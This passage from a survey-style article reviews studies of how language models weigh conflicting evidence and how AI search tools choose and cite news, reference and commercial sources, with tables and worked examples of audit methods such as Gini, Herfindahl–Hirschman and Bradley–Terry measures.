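| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
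| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better observer, yet the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol switched every time.

The near-perfect figures show that a model can pick out the better record when there is one, but not that it has read both records accurately. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie in 0.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 4.3%. Qwen3.8-27B gave both exact scores correctly only 36.2% of the time. Poor reading can't explain the whole gap, though, because the effects barely changed when the analysis was limited to scenarios in which a model identified the better observer in both versions.

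The settings may explain some of the difference. The Qwen models ran without extended reasoning, while the commercial models ran at their providers' default settings. GPT-6 Sol may therefore have had a chance to work through the records, which Qwen3.8-27B did not have.

### Copies, dates and paragraph order

The "independent evidence" column compares reports that trace back to separate observations with reports that trace back to the same one. Zhang and colleagues also built up the reports one step at a time. A messenger passes on a record, then repeats it, and then a second messenger passes on the same record. In the last step, the only one that adds new evidence, the second messenger passes on a different record that supports the same answer.

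GPT-5.4 responded mostly to new evidence, as it should. Repetition moved its choices by 2.7 points, a second messenger by another 1.3 and a separate record by 75.0. The same changes moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17.3, 9.7 and 27.0 points, so repetition and a second messenger together had as much effect as a separate record. GPT-6 Sol moved 23.0 points away from a claim when the messenger repeated it, and 42.3 points towards it when a separate record backed it. The table gives only 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol because it uses a different arrangement of the reports, so a single number for the weight a model gives to independence can mislead.

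These repetition effects are mostly smaller than the 30 points that Schuster and colleagues measured. That study used older models, but the tests also differ. Zhang and colleagues' prompts identify the record each message comes from, while web pages that copy one another rarely identify their source.

These scenarios separate when something happened from where it appears in the prompt. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10 a.m., a report places it elsewhere at either 8 a.m. or noon, and the question is where it was at 2 p.m. The report's time should matter a great deal, because the noon report is newer than the trusted record and the 8 a.m. report is older. Changing that time moved GPT-6 Sol's answers by 99.8 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 25.3. Paragraph order should not matter, but Qwen3.5-27B's answers moved 43.7 points towards whichever location came last. If an auditor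 had always put the newer report last, much of this order effect would have looked like attention to dates.

The models differ most when the evidence leaves the question open. Most of these differences disappeared once a trusted record gave the binder's location at 2 p.m., and every model in the table then answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

### Telling a model how to weigh its evidence

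Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts as a structured list made no further difference. Adding a general rule to consider past reliability, evidence quality, independence and timing raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at a similar level, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B never moved by more than 0.6 points.

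The gains in the two larger models fit Khan and colleagues' finding that models use a fact in the prompt more readily than they ignore a source's name. But relying more on track records will not always make a model more accurate, and these scenarios can't test accuracy because they have no correct answers.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used problems for which they could calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give. Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that issue three reports each. Every report has a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt gives the degree to which a source's reports depend on one another.

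Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first, and that one report of "yes" from a source raises the probability of "yes" to 65%. If the source issues three such reports and they are copies, they count as one report and the probability stays at 65%. If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, and the probability rises to 86%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the three count as about 1.7 independent reports, and the probability is 74%. Ignoring the second and third reports is therefore right only if they are exact copies.

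Shao and colleagues then told four models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct probability, with average squared error rising by 0.044 for both. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 problems, and its error fell by 0.014 because its answers had been poor to begin with. Claude Haiku 5.5 got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Across the four models, those that followed the instruction more closely on independent reports benefited less from it.

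## Counting the sources that AI search tools cite

In a citation audit, researchers send questions to a live product and build the product's citation profile from the links in its answers, rather than choosing the documents themselves as they would in a controlled test.

Some early audits checked whether the links were correct. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. That result is now mostly of historical interest. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots in February 2026, and four of them correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice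 questions about same-day news. The two tasks are too different for these results to show how much the tools have improved.

### Choosing the questions

Some auditors use questions that real people have asked. Yang took them from Search Arena, a public platform where people typed whatever they liked, saw answers from two AI search models and picked the better answer. The Search Arena dataset holds 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, but the platform's visitors may not be typical of chatbot users in what they ask. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) searched the same dataset for English questions on politics, health and the environment. The only environmental questions they found were about the weather, so they added 280 from the 2023 logs of a climate-science chatbot. After they removed questions specific to countries other than the United States, they had 712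 in total.

Other auditors start from known articles. Suzgun and colleagues generated 25 questions a day from new stories in each of six regional BBC services. In *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study, Bridgman and Owen (2026) based questions on 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets. This method shows whether chatbots credit the outlet that did the reporting. But the results depend on which outlets supplied the articles, so a count based on BBC stories would probably exaggerate how often chatbots cite the BBC in general.

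### Fixing the conditions

Citation profiles change quickly. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed three products for 90 days and measured whether the pages they cited most from a given website stayed the same. After two weeks, 47% of the variation between pages was still shared for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 29%, 14% and 0%. Whole sites may be steadier than single pages, but auditors comparing products should still query them all over the same days. Some of the turnover may come from new pages replacing old ones. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), the estimated half-life of cited pages was about 39 days for time-sensitive questions and 68 days for others.

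The auditor also has to choose between the chat window and the API, which lets other software query the model. The API is convenient and cheap. Bridgman and Owen collected and coded more than 21,000 responses for about $252. But the two routes can return very different sources. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sent the same questions from a social-bias benchmark through both. Of all the pages cited, 72% appeared in chat-window responses and 31% in API responses, so only about 3% appeared in both. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also concluded that API results cannot substitute for the sources consumers see. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore used an automated browser to type their questions into the products' own websites.

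Country, language, device and account can all affect the result. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that generative search results varied more than Google's ordinary results from run to run, between types of device, and after small edits to the query. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), AI agents chose citations from a fixed pool of articles, and their choices shifted to the right when the user identified as a Republican or expressed distrust of the media. A new account with no saved memories gives a clean baseline, but it may not show what any particular group of users sees.

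### From links to categories

Gemini's API returns redirect addresses that hide the destination, and Suzgun and colleagues could not trace them automatically. Bridgman and Owen instead read the site's name from the title attached to each citation.

How an audit categorizes sites can change its result as much as the links do. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, government websites received 33% of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited sites. Nearly half of these government citations went to PubMed and PubMed Central, which the US government runs but which hold journal articles and abstracts. Counting them as research would reduce the government share to under 18%. Yang could not categorize 60% of all links because they led to sites outside the lists of news outlets and the 200 domains classified by hand.

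Pooling the links from all products can also mislead. Perplexity's models supplied 70% of the links in Yang's dataset because they cited far more pages per answer, so a pooled total mostly describes Perplexity. Averaging answer by answer, however, can give an answer with one right-leaning link as much weight as an answer with three. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* repeated its analysis with less weight on short lists and got the same main results.

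A link is also weak evidence of how much of the answer came from the page. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared sources cited in the same answers and found that Google's AI Overviews drew much less of their text from social media and forums than from other sources. Counting links would therefore exaggerate Reddit's influence.

### News citations in spring 2025

Yang analyzed 366,087 citations from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The table covers the 32,865 that linked to news sites. Its percentages for quality and political leaning exclude sites without a score.

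| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| Different news sites | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the top 20 sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| High-quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations. No site received more than 4.3% of Google's or 3.2% of Perplexity's. Models from the same company cited very similar sets of news sites, with much less overlap between companies.

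Yang also tested whether people preferred answers with better sources, using 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. The analysis used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score s and assumes that

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length, its number of links and the share of its news links that go to high-quality sites, with the weights estimated from the data. Longer answers won more often, but none of the weights for quality or political leaning differed significantly from zero. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to bad sources, because most of the cited news sites had high quality scores, so few comparisons can have offered a clear contrast in quality, and many users may not have looked at the links.

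These products have changed a great deal since Yang's data was collected in spring 2025. OpenAI's models averaged 1.8 links per response in that data, while ChatGPT averaged 14.7 in Allaham and Diakopoulos's 2026 audit, the most of the four products. Part of the difference may come from the questions, and from using ChatGPT's own website instead of Search Arena. The *Guardian* and PBS were the only news sites in the 2026 audit's top 25, well behind Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Reddit, although questions about health and climate would favour reference and research sites anyway. Yang's percentages should not be used to describe current products.

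### Measuring concentration

The Gini index measures how unequally citations are spread. For U sites, where site i receives xᵢ citations and the average is x̄,

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every i and j) / (2U²x̄)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site out of many gets nearly all of them. Suppose a product cites five outlets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times. The differences between outlets, counting each pair twice, add up to 500 and the average is 20 citations, so G is 500 / (2 × 25 × 20), or 0.50. Now suppose the product also cites five more outlets once each. The differences add up to 1,450, the average falls to 10.5, and G rises to 1,450 / (2 × 100 × 10.5), or 0.69. Judged by G alone, citations have become much more concentrated, but the top outlet's share has fallen from 60% to 57% and the product now cites twice as many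 outlets.

Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google in Yang's table but a lower share of citations going to its top 20 sites, because its models cited many more sites, often only once or twice. The two measures also conflict in Allaham and Diakopoulos's figures. Perplexity's 25 most-cited sites received 31.6% of its citations and ChatGPT's received 29.9%, but ChatGPT had the higher Gini index, at 0.65 against 0.56. An auditor should report both measures and compare samples of similar size, because a longer audit will usually find more sites that the product cites only once.

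Competition regulators use another measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares. In the example, this is 60² + 20² + 10² + 5² + 5², or 4,150. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same concentration, here 2.4. With the five extra outlets, the index falls to 3,769 and the equivalent number rises to 2.7. Rarely cited outlets hardly affect this index, so it doesn't have the Gini index's problem.

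*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) used this index to compare AI citations with web traffic to the same news sites in 76 countries. For all five AI systems tested, citations were usually more concentrated than traffic. The median ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. The systems' rankings of outlets typically correlated more strongly with each other (0.65) than with traffic rankings (0.51), so the systems were not simply following popularity. Some extra concentration may be unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few links. Carragher also cites an estimate that users click on about one AI citation in twenty, so citation counts don't show how many people visit a site.

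### Political leaning

In Yang's data, left-leaning sites received roughly 20 to 50 times as many citations as right-leaning ones, depending on the company, though most news citations went to centrist sites. *El País* and *Le Monde*, whose scores reflect only their American audience, made up more than a fifth of OpenAI's left-leaning share. The scarcity of right-leaning sites is a firmer finding, because reclassifying those papers as centrist would add no right-leaning citations.

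The scarcity could come from a preference for highly rated outlets, from the search engine's ranking, or from publishers that block AI crawlers, and the count cannot distinguish between these causes.

The choice of cut-off matters for leaning scores, as it does for quality scores. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested GPT models with web search on political claims, and the models cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact more than any other source. PolitiFact has a NewsGuard score of 100 and a leaning score of −0.3. The study reports that the models tended to cite left-leaning sources, but Yang's cut-off of −0.33 would put PolitiFact in the centre. Publishing the whole distribution of scores avoids relying on a single cut-off.

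*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found a rightward skew in Iceland, where 57% of one service's 153 citations to Icelandic news outlets went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. Across 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The audit covered only one service in a small country, but it shows that AI search tools' citations don't always lean left.

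### Pages that AI wrote

Allaham and Diakopoulos mainly wanted to know how many of the cited pages were AI-generated. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers' software could read 19,154 of them. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

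The detector made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before ChatGPT's release and 200 newly generated ones. But when tested on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, it judged 31.4% to be human-written. If AI wrote all of those articles, the true share of AI-written pages among the readable ones is probably above 16%. The share among all cited pages could be lower, at 11.6% (3,056 pages) if AI wrote none of the unreadable ones.

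Two thirds of the sites with any AI-generated pages had only one. But Pangram flagged all 62 pages from iere.org, an environmental site, and all 28 from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". It also flagged 35 of the 78 pages from the *Times of India*. AI-generated pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these were. But a page that only rewrites other pages adds no independent evidence when a chatbot cites it alongside them. Domain quality scores rate whole sites, so they would not identify a newspaper's AI-generated articles.

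The best-known site of this kind is Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that much of its content derives from Wikipedia, but that it cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. They found dozens of links to sites such as the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia could pass on claims from sites it would never cite directly, and an audit that counts domains would record only the link to Grokipedia.

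So far Grokipedia seems to be a minor source. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, estimates that mentions of Grokipedia in Google's AI Overviews fell from a peak of 1,000 a day in January 2026 to 132 a day by April.

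### State-controlled media

Carragher tested whether AI systems favour state-controlled outlets. The test used a list that classifies outlets by ownership, funding and editorial independence, which puts public broadcasters such as the BBC in a separate category. For questions in English, none of the five systems clearly favoured state-controlled outlets beyond what the outlets' traffic would predict.

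For other languages, Carragher used the Search Arena conversations from spring 2025. When people asked in their own country's language and the answer cited that country's outlets, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial ones with the same traffic. The gap arose because commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the citations expected from their traffic, while state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the expected number (1.01 times).

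Most of the language effect also came from two countries. Questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state-controlled media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin drew 2.5 times as many to Chinese state-controlled media. When Carragher gave each of ten countries equal weight, the typical ratio of citations to traffic was 2.71, but the confidence interval, from 0.14 to 9.87, was too wide to support a general rule.

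The supply of pages may explain part of the pattern, since a search in some less widely used languages may find few alternatives to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up a substantial share of all web text in several such languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

Carragher's test counts only a country's own outlets, so it misses state media aimed at foreign audiences. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini cited arabic.rt.com, the Arabic site of the Russian state broadcaster RT, for questions in Arabic. Link counts also miss propaganda that a chatbot repeats without a link. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a 2025 audit in which ten chatbots repeated false narratives from a Russian network in about a third of their responses.

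### Journalism that gets no credit

Citation counts leave out answers that rely on someone's reporting but don't link to any source. Bridgman and Owen asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories from before a model's training cut-off, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those gave no source at all. Accuracy dropped sharply for later stories, so the knowledge probably came from training. The test can't show whether the models learned it from newspapers, news agencies or Wikipedia.

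Bridgman and Owen then turned web search on and asked each company's cheaper model about the subjects of the 140 articles. When asked an ordinary question, the models linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time, but named the outlet that had published the article only 1% to 16% of the time. They conveyed some of an article's distinctive reporting almost as often for paywalled outlets (64% of cases) as for free ones (70%).

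The models gave more credit when the question named the outlet and ended with "Please cite your sources". They then named it in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of responses. Much of this could be an echo, since a model asked about "the *Toronto Star*'s recent reporting" will naturally mention the *Toronto Star*. The links are a better test, and they improved for only two of the four:

| | Linked to a Canadian news site, ordinary question | Linked, outlet named and sources requested |
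|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% |

Credit can also go to the wrong publisher. When Bridgman and Owen tried a few questions in the consumer products, Claude reported facts from a *Toronto Star* story about a cancelled condo project but attributed them to *Toronto Life*, which was free to read. A citation count would miss the *Star*'s contribution to that answer.

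### Differences between languages

The six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered 79% of questions correctly in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in each of the other five languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site (3.1% of citations). Of the most-cited Indian news sites, only aajtak.in (2.2%) publishes mainly in Hindi. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models based their answers on English sources that gave 10% to 12%.

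English Wikipedia's lead does not by itself show that most of the sources were in English. A single large site can come first with 3.1% of citations while hundreds of small Hindi outlets together receive more. To find out, an auditor should add up citations by language as well as by site.

The chatbots also differed widely in how often they cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC story. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its content without permission. Those restrictions, rather than the model's own ranking of sources, may explain why Claude never cited the BBC.

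### Counts by marketing firms

The most frequently updated citation counts come from firms that help brands appear in AI answers. These counts are weak evidence, mainly because outsiders cannot check the questions used to produce them, but also because the firms sell services that depend on the subject seeming important. According to Carragher, Ahrefs takes its questions from the "People Also Ask" boxes in Google's results, keeps the full set private, and favours English and the United States. Carragher's comparison with traffic relies on the same data.

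Estimates of how often AI search tools cite Wikipedia depend heavily on the method. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking that Ahrefs keeps up to date, lists it second, after Reddit. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?*, which uses data from 977 customer accounts, puts it at 0.96% of citations from OpenAI's products. Allaham and Diakopoulos found English Wikipedia in first place, with 3.6% of citations across four products. All three could be right, because a site can rank second with less than 1% of citations if the rest are spread across enough sites. But Limy's figure may be lower partly because answers to questions that matter to a firm's customers are likely to cite shops and reviews more than an encyclopedia.

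Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Limy reports that Wikipedia's share across all products fell from 0.52% to 0.27% between March and April 2026. A drop that sudden could come from a change in the products or in what Limy measured, and readers cannot tell which.

Carragher compared Ahrefs' figures with Search Arena's for 3,964 news sites and found a correlation of 0.54 between the logarithms of the counts. That correlation is high enough for the counts to suggest which sites an auditor should look for, but the shares should come from an audit that publishes its questions.

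## Separating the search engine's choices from the model's

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot links to one newspaper, the *Courier*, five times as often as to another, the *Gazette*. The model may prefer the *Courier*, or the search engine may return more *Courier* pages. To find out, an auditor needs to know which pages the engine returned for each question as well as which ones the answer cited.

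### Two newspapers, retrieved and cited

In this invented example, the auditor has both lists and has also noted where each page appeared in the search results.

| | *Courier* pages retrieved | *Courier* pages cited | Citation rate | *Gazette* pages retrieved | *Gazette* pages cited | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three results | 100 | 40 | 40% | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| Lower results | 300 | 40 | 13% | 15 | 2 | 13% |
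| All results | 400 | 80 | 20% | 50 | 16 | 32% |

The ratio between the two papers' citations is the product of two other ratios:

ratio of citations = ratio of pages retrieved × ratio of citation rates

The search engine returned eight times as many pages from the *Courier* as from the other source, but the model was 0.625 times as likely to cite each one. The *Courier* therefore got five times as many citations (8 × 0.625 = 5), and its lead comes entirely from retrieval.

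At the same position in the search results, the model cites the two newspapers at the same rate. The *Gazette* has a higher rate in the bottom row because 70% of its pages were among the first three results, compared with 25% of the *Courier*'s, and this model cites earlier results more often. An auditor who looked only at that row might wrongly report that the model favors the *Gazette*.

Equal citation rates at equal positions still don't prove that the model has no preference between sources. If the *Courier*'s pages generally answered the questions better, a model with no preference would have cited them more often. A fair comparison has to match the pages on content as well as position.

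### Citation rates in real chat logs

Few studies of live products have the list of retrieved pages. Amani and colleagues had it because users donated chat logs that included the search results. They also sent a fixed set of prompts to the same companies' models through the API.

| | Results per user prompt (logs) | Pages cited per answer (logs) | Citation rate (logs) | Citation rate (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
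| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | not reported |

A low citation rate can result from a search engine that returns many pages rather than from a selective model. ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited similar numbers of pages per answer, but ChatGPT's search returned three times as many, so its citation rate was lower. Grok's rate was about 14 times as high through the API as in the logs. The prompts and model versions differed, but a rate that can change this much describes the whole product more than the model. Comparing two outlets' rates within one product is therefore safer than comparing rates between products.

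Some cited pages never appeared in the search results. They made up about 5% of the pages that ChatGPT and Claude cited in the logs, under 1% of Grok's and none of DeepSeek's. Amani and colleagues attribute these links to the model's memory, though they acknowledge they can't observe this directly. An auditor should count such links separately, because they have no matching entry among the retrieved pages and would inflate an outlet's citation rate.

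The models also appear to have favoured well-known sites. In the logs, cited pages came from sites with more traffic than those in the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but the ranking they used, Tranco, measures popularity. Popular sites may also appear higher in the results, in which case position could explain the pattern, as it does for the *Gazette*.

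### The model's part in the search

The model influences which pages the engine retrieves because it writes the search queries. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) looked for this effect in *The Popular Get More Popular*, using shopping, insurance and travel questions for the Italian market that named no brands. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it sees any results, so a brand name in that query most likely comes from the model's own knowledge. Monaco and colleagues report that popular brands sometimes gained an advantage this way. The engine would then return more pages about those brands, and an auditor might wrongly attribute their whole advantage to the engine.

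They also asked each question with web search on and off. The model's answers already favoured popular brands when search was off, and turning it on did not correct this. The comparison helps when an auditor can't see the list of retrieved results, but the auditor has to check that the model actually searched. With search enabled, GPT-5.5 used it in 98% of calls and Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 44%.

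Monaco and colleagues use "citation rate" differently, to mean the share of answers that cite a brand's official website. If the search engine never returns that website, their rate falls towards zero, but the share of the site's retrieved pages that get cited is undefined because there are no retrieved pages to count. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires knowing which of the two measures each study reports.

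### Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results

Outsiders can't see which pages Google supplies to the model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used the first page of ordinary results as a substitute. The researchers ran 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. They used Lin and colleagues' merged quality scores to rate the sites cited in the Overviews and those on the first page of results.

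The pages the Overviews cited had an average score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first-page results. These averages cover only pages from sites with a score, which were 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the first-page results. The gap also appeared with two other sets of ratings, but a third set showed a small difference in the other direction that could be due to chance.

Much of the gap depends on results that few people would reach. The first page had about 32 links on average, and half of all the links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the Overviews' citations. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the two lists within each query, starting with only the top result and then including more:

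| First-page results included | Average score, Overview | Average score, first page |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overviews' averages differ slightly between rows because each row includes only queries with a scored site on both lists. The Overviews cited better sources than the first page as a whole, but slightly worse ones than its top few results. Someone who usually clicks the first link would not have got a better source from the Overview.

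On average, 29.8% of the domains that an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results. The pages from those domains scored slightly higher than the other cited pages, at 0.757 against 0.724. Overviews therefore draw on a different selection of pages from the one Google shows below them, but this doesn't show that the model made the selection. Google may have run further searches and given the model pages that weren't on the first page. Xu and colleagues couldn't check this because they could count only the pages cited, not the pages retrieved.

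### AI search tools and traditional search engines

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison with the same limitation in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. In summer 2025 they sent 55,936 queries to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. Of the domains that appeared, 37% were only in the AI tools' citations, 38% were in both, and the rest were only in the Google or Bing results.

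The 37% is easy to overinterpret. The researchers collected only the first page of Google and Bing results, so a domain "unique" to AI tools might have been on the second page. Copilot also supplied nearly half of the AI tools' citations, so the pooled figure may be a poor guide to the other five.

When an AI tool and a traditional engine returned the same domain for a query, that domain's most common rank in the traditional engine's results was first. It ranked first in 23% of the matches with Bing and 15% of those with Google. Zhang, Ye and colleagues take this to mean that AI tools prioritise top-ranked sites. The same pattern would appear if those pages also came first in the list the model received and the model had a position bias towards earlier results.

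Apart from ChatGPT, the AI tools tended to cite less popular sites than Google and Bing did. This seems to contradict Amani and colleagues' finding that models cite the more popular of the sites they retrieve. Both could be right if the search step retrieves many obscure sites and the model then picks the better-known ones. A citation count would not reveal either of these opposing effects. This is only one possible explanation, since the two studies covered different products at different times.

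### Matching items and rotating their positions

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) controlled for both content and position while using real search results. The study gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or research papers. Each model wrote its own query, and the search service Tavily returned up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address. The model could not open the pages, but it could select any number of results as suitable or search again.

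Every model used the same search service, so differences between companies' search engines could not affect the results. This helps isolate the model's preferences, but the study therefore doesn't describe what users of any particular product see.

The first step was to match items that met the same requirements. A separate model read each title and extract, with the source's name removed, and recorded which of the user's requirements the item met. For example, if someone wants a blue, machine-washable shirt and the extracts from Walmart and Amazon both describe one, those two items match. An eBay shirt whose extract mentions only that it is washable matches neither. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

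Next, Song and colleagues showed the model a list of ten results ten times, rotating it by one place each time so that each item appeared once in every position. They then compared whether the model selected the Walmart shirt when it was first with whether it selected the Amazon shirt when it was first, and so on down the list. If the model selected both shirts or neither, the comparison counted as a tie.

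These results can't simply be averaged for each source, because sources face different rivals. A hotel site that mostly competed with Facebook pages might win often only because the models avoid Facebook. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each source a strength that has to fit its results against all its rivals at once. Yang used the version without ties to compare chatbot answers. With ties, the probabilities for two sources with strengths a and b are

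P(only the first selected) = a / (a + b + t√(ab))

P(only the second selected) = b / (a + b + t√(ab))

P(tie) = t√(ab) / (a + b + t√(ab))

where t reflects how common ties are. Software adjusts the strengths and t until the observed results are as probable as possible.

Song and colleagues then converted each strength into a preference score, the predicted difference between how often the model selects a source and how often it selects an average source with a strength of 1. Suppose a site has a strength of 4 and t is 5. The denominator is 4 + 1 + 5 × 2, or 15. The model selects only this site's item in 4 of 15 comparisons and only the average source's item in 1 of 15. The other 10 are ties. The score is therefore 3/15, or 20 percentage points.

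Finally, they called a source preferred or avoided only if its rating was further from average than chance could plausibly explain, and neutral otherwise. A source may therefore be labelled neutral only because there was too little data on it. Giving each source a single rating is also a simplification. Across pairs of sources, the results predicted from these ratings correlated with the actual results at between 0.54 and 0.76.

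### A worse item from a preferred source

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest preference scores across the 12 models for some of the most common sources.

| Task | Source | Range of preference scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Walmart | +11 to +25 |
| Shopping | Amazon | −6 to +27 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 to +21 |
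| Hotels | Expedia | −21 to −3 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 to −19 |
| Research papers | arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| Research papers | Medium | −26 to −5 |

The models mostly preferred and avoided the same sites. Amazon was an exception, since GPT-5.4 nano avoided it and the other 11 models preferred it. The type of site doesn't fully explain the preferences, because they differed between Booking.com and Expedia, which both sell hotel rooms.

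To test whether these preferences could outweigh an item's merits, Song and colleagues paired items that differed by exactly one requirement. They counted only comparisons in which the model selected just one of the two items. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sources were swapped, they chose the worse item 2% of the time, and when both sources were neutral, 19%.

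Avoidance of some sources seems to have affected the models' choices more than preference for others. In each task, most models passed over the better item more often when it came from an avoided source and competed with one from a neutral source than when it came from a neutral source and competed with one from a preferred source. A retailer that models avoid could lose sales even when its product fits the request better.

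But the 68% does not isolate the effect of the source's name, because the items are matched only on the requirements in the request and can differ in many other ways. A hotel's Facebook page and its Booking.com page might both mention a pool, but the Booking.com page may also have clearer information about rooms and prices. Any such advantage would both raise Booking.com's preference score and help its items win these comparisons.

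### Hiding and swapping the source

Song and colleagues ran two more tests to isolate the effect of a source's name. In the first, they reran 11 of the models on the same search results with the web addresses removed and the sources' names replaced by "the website". They then restored the addresses, and finally the names in the text.

Restoring everything that had been removed raised the scores of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. Both shifts were modest compared with the median scores among the most common sources, which were +15 for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The comparison is inexact because the averages cover different groups of sources, but a good part of the original preference probably came from the items themselves, or from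 a writing style that still hinted at the source.

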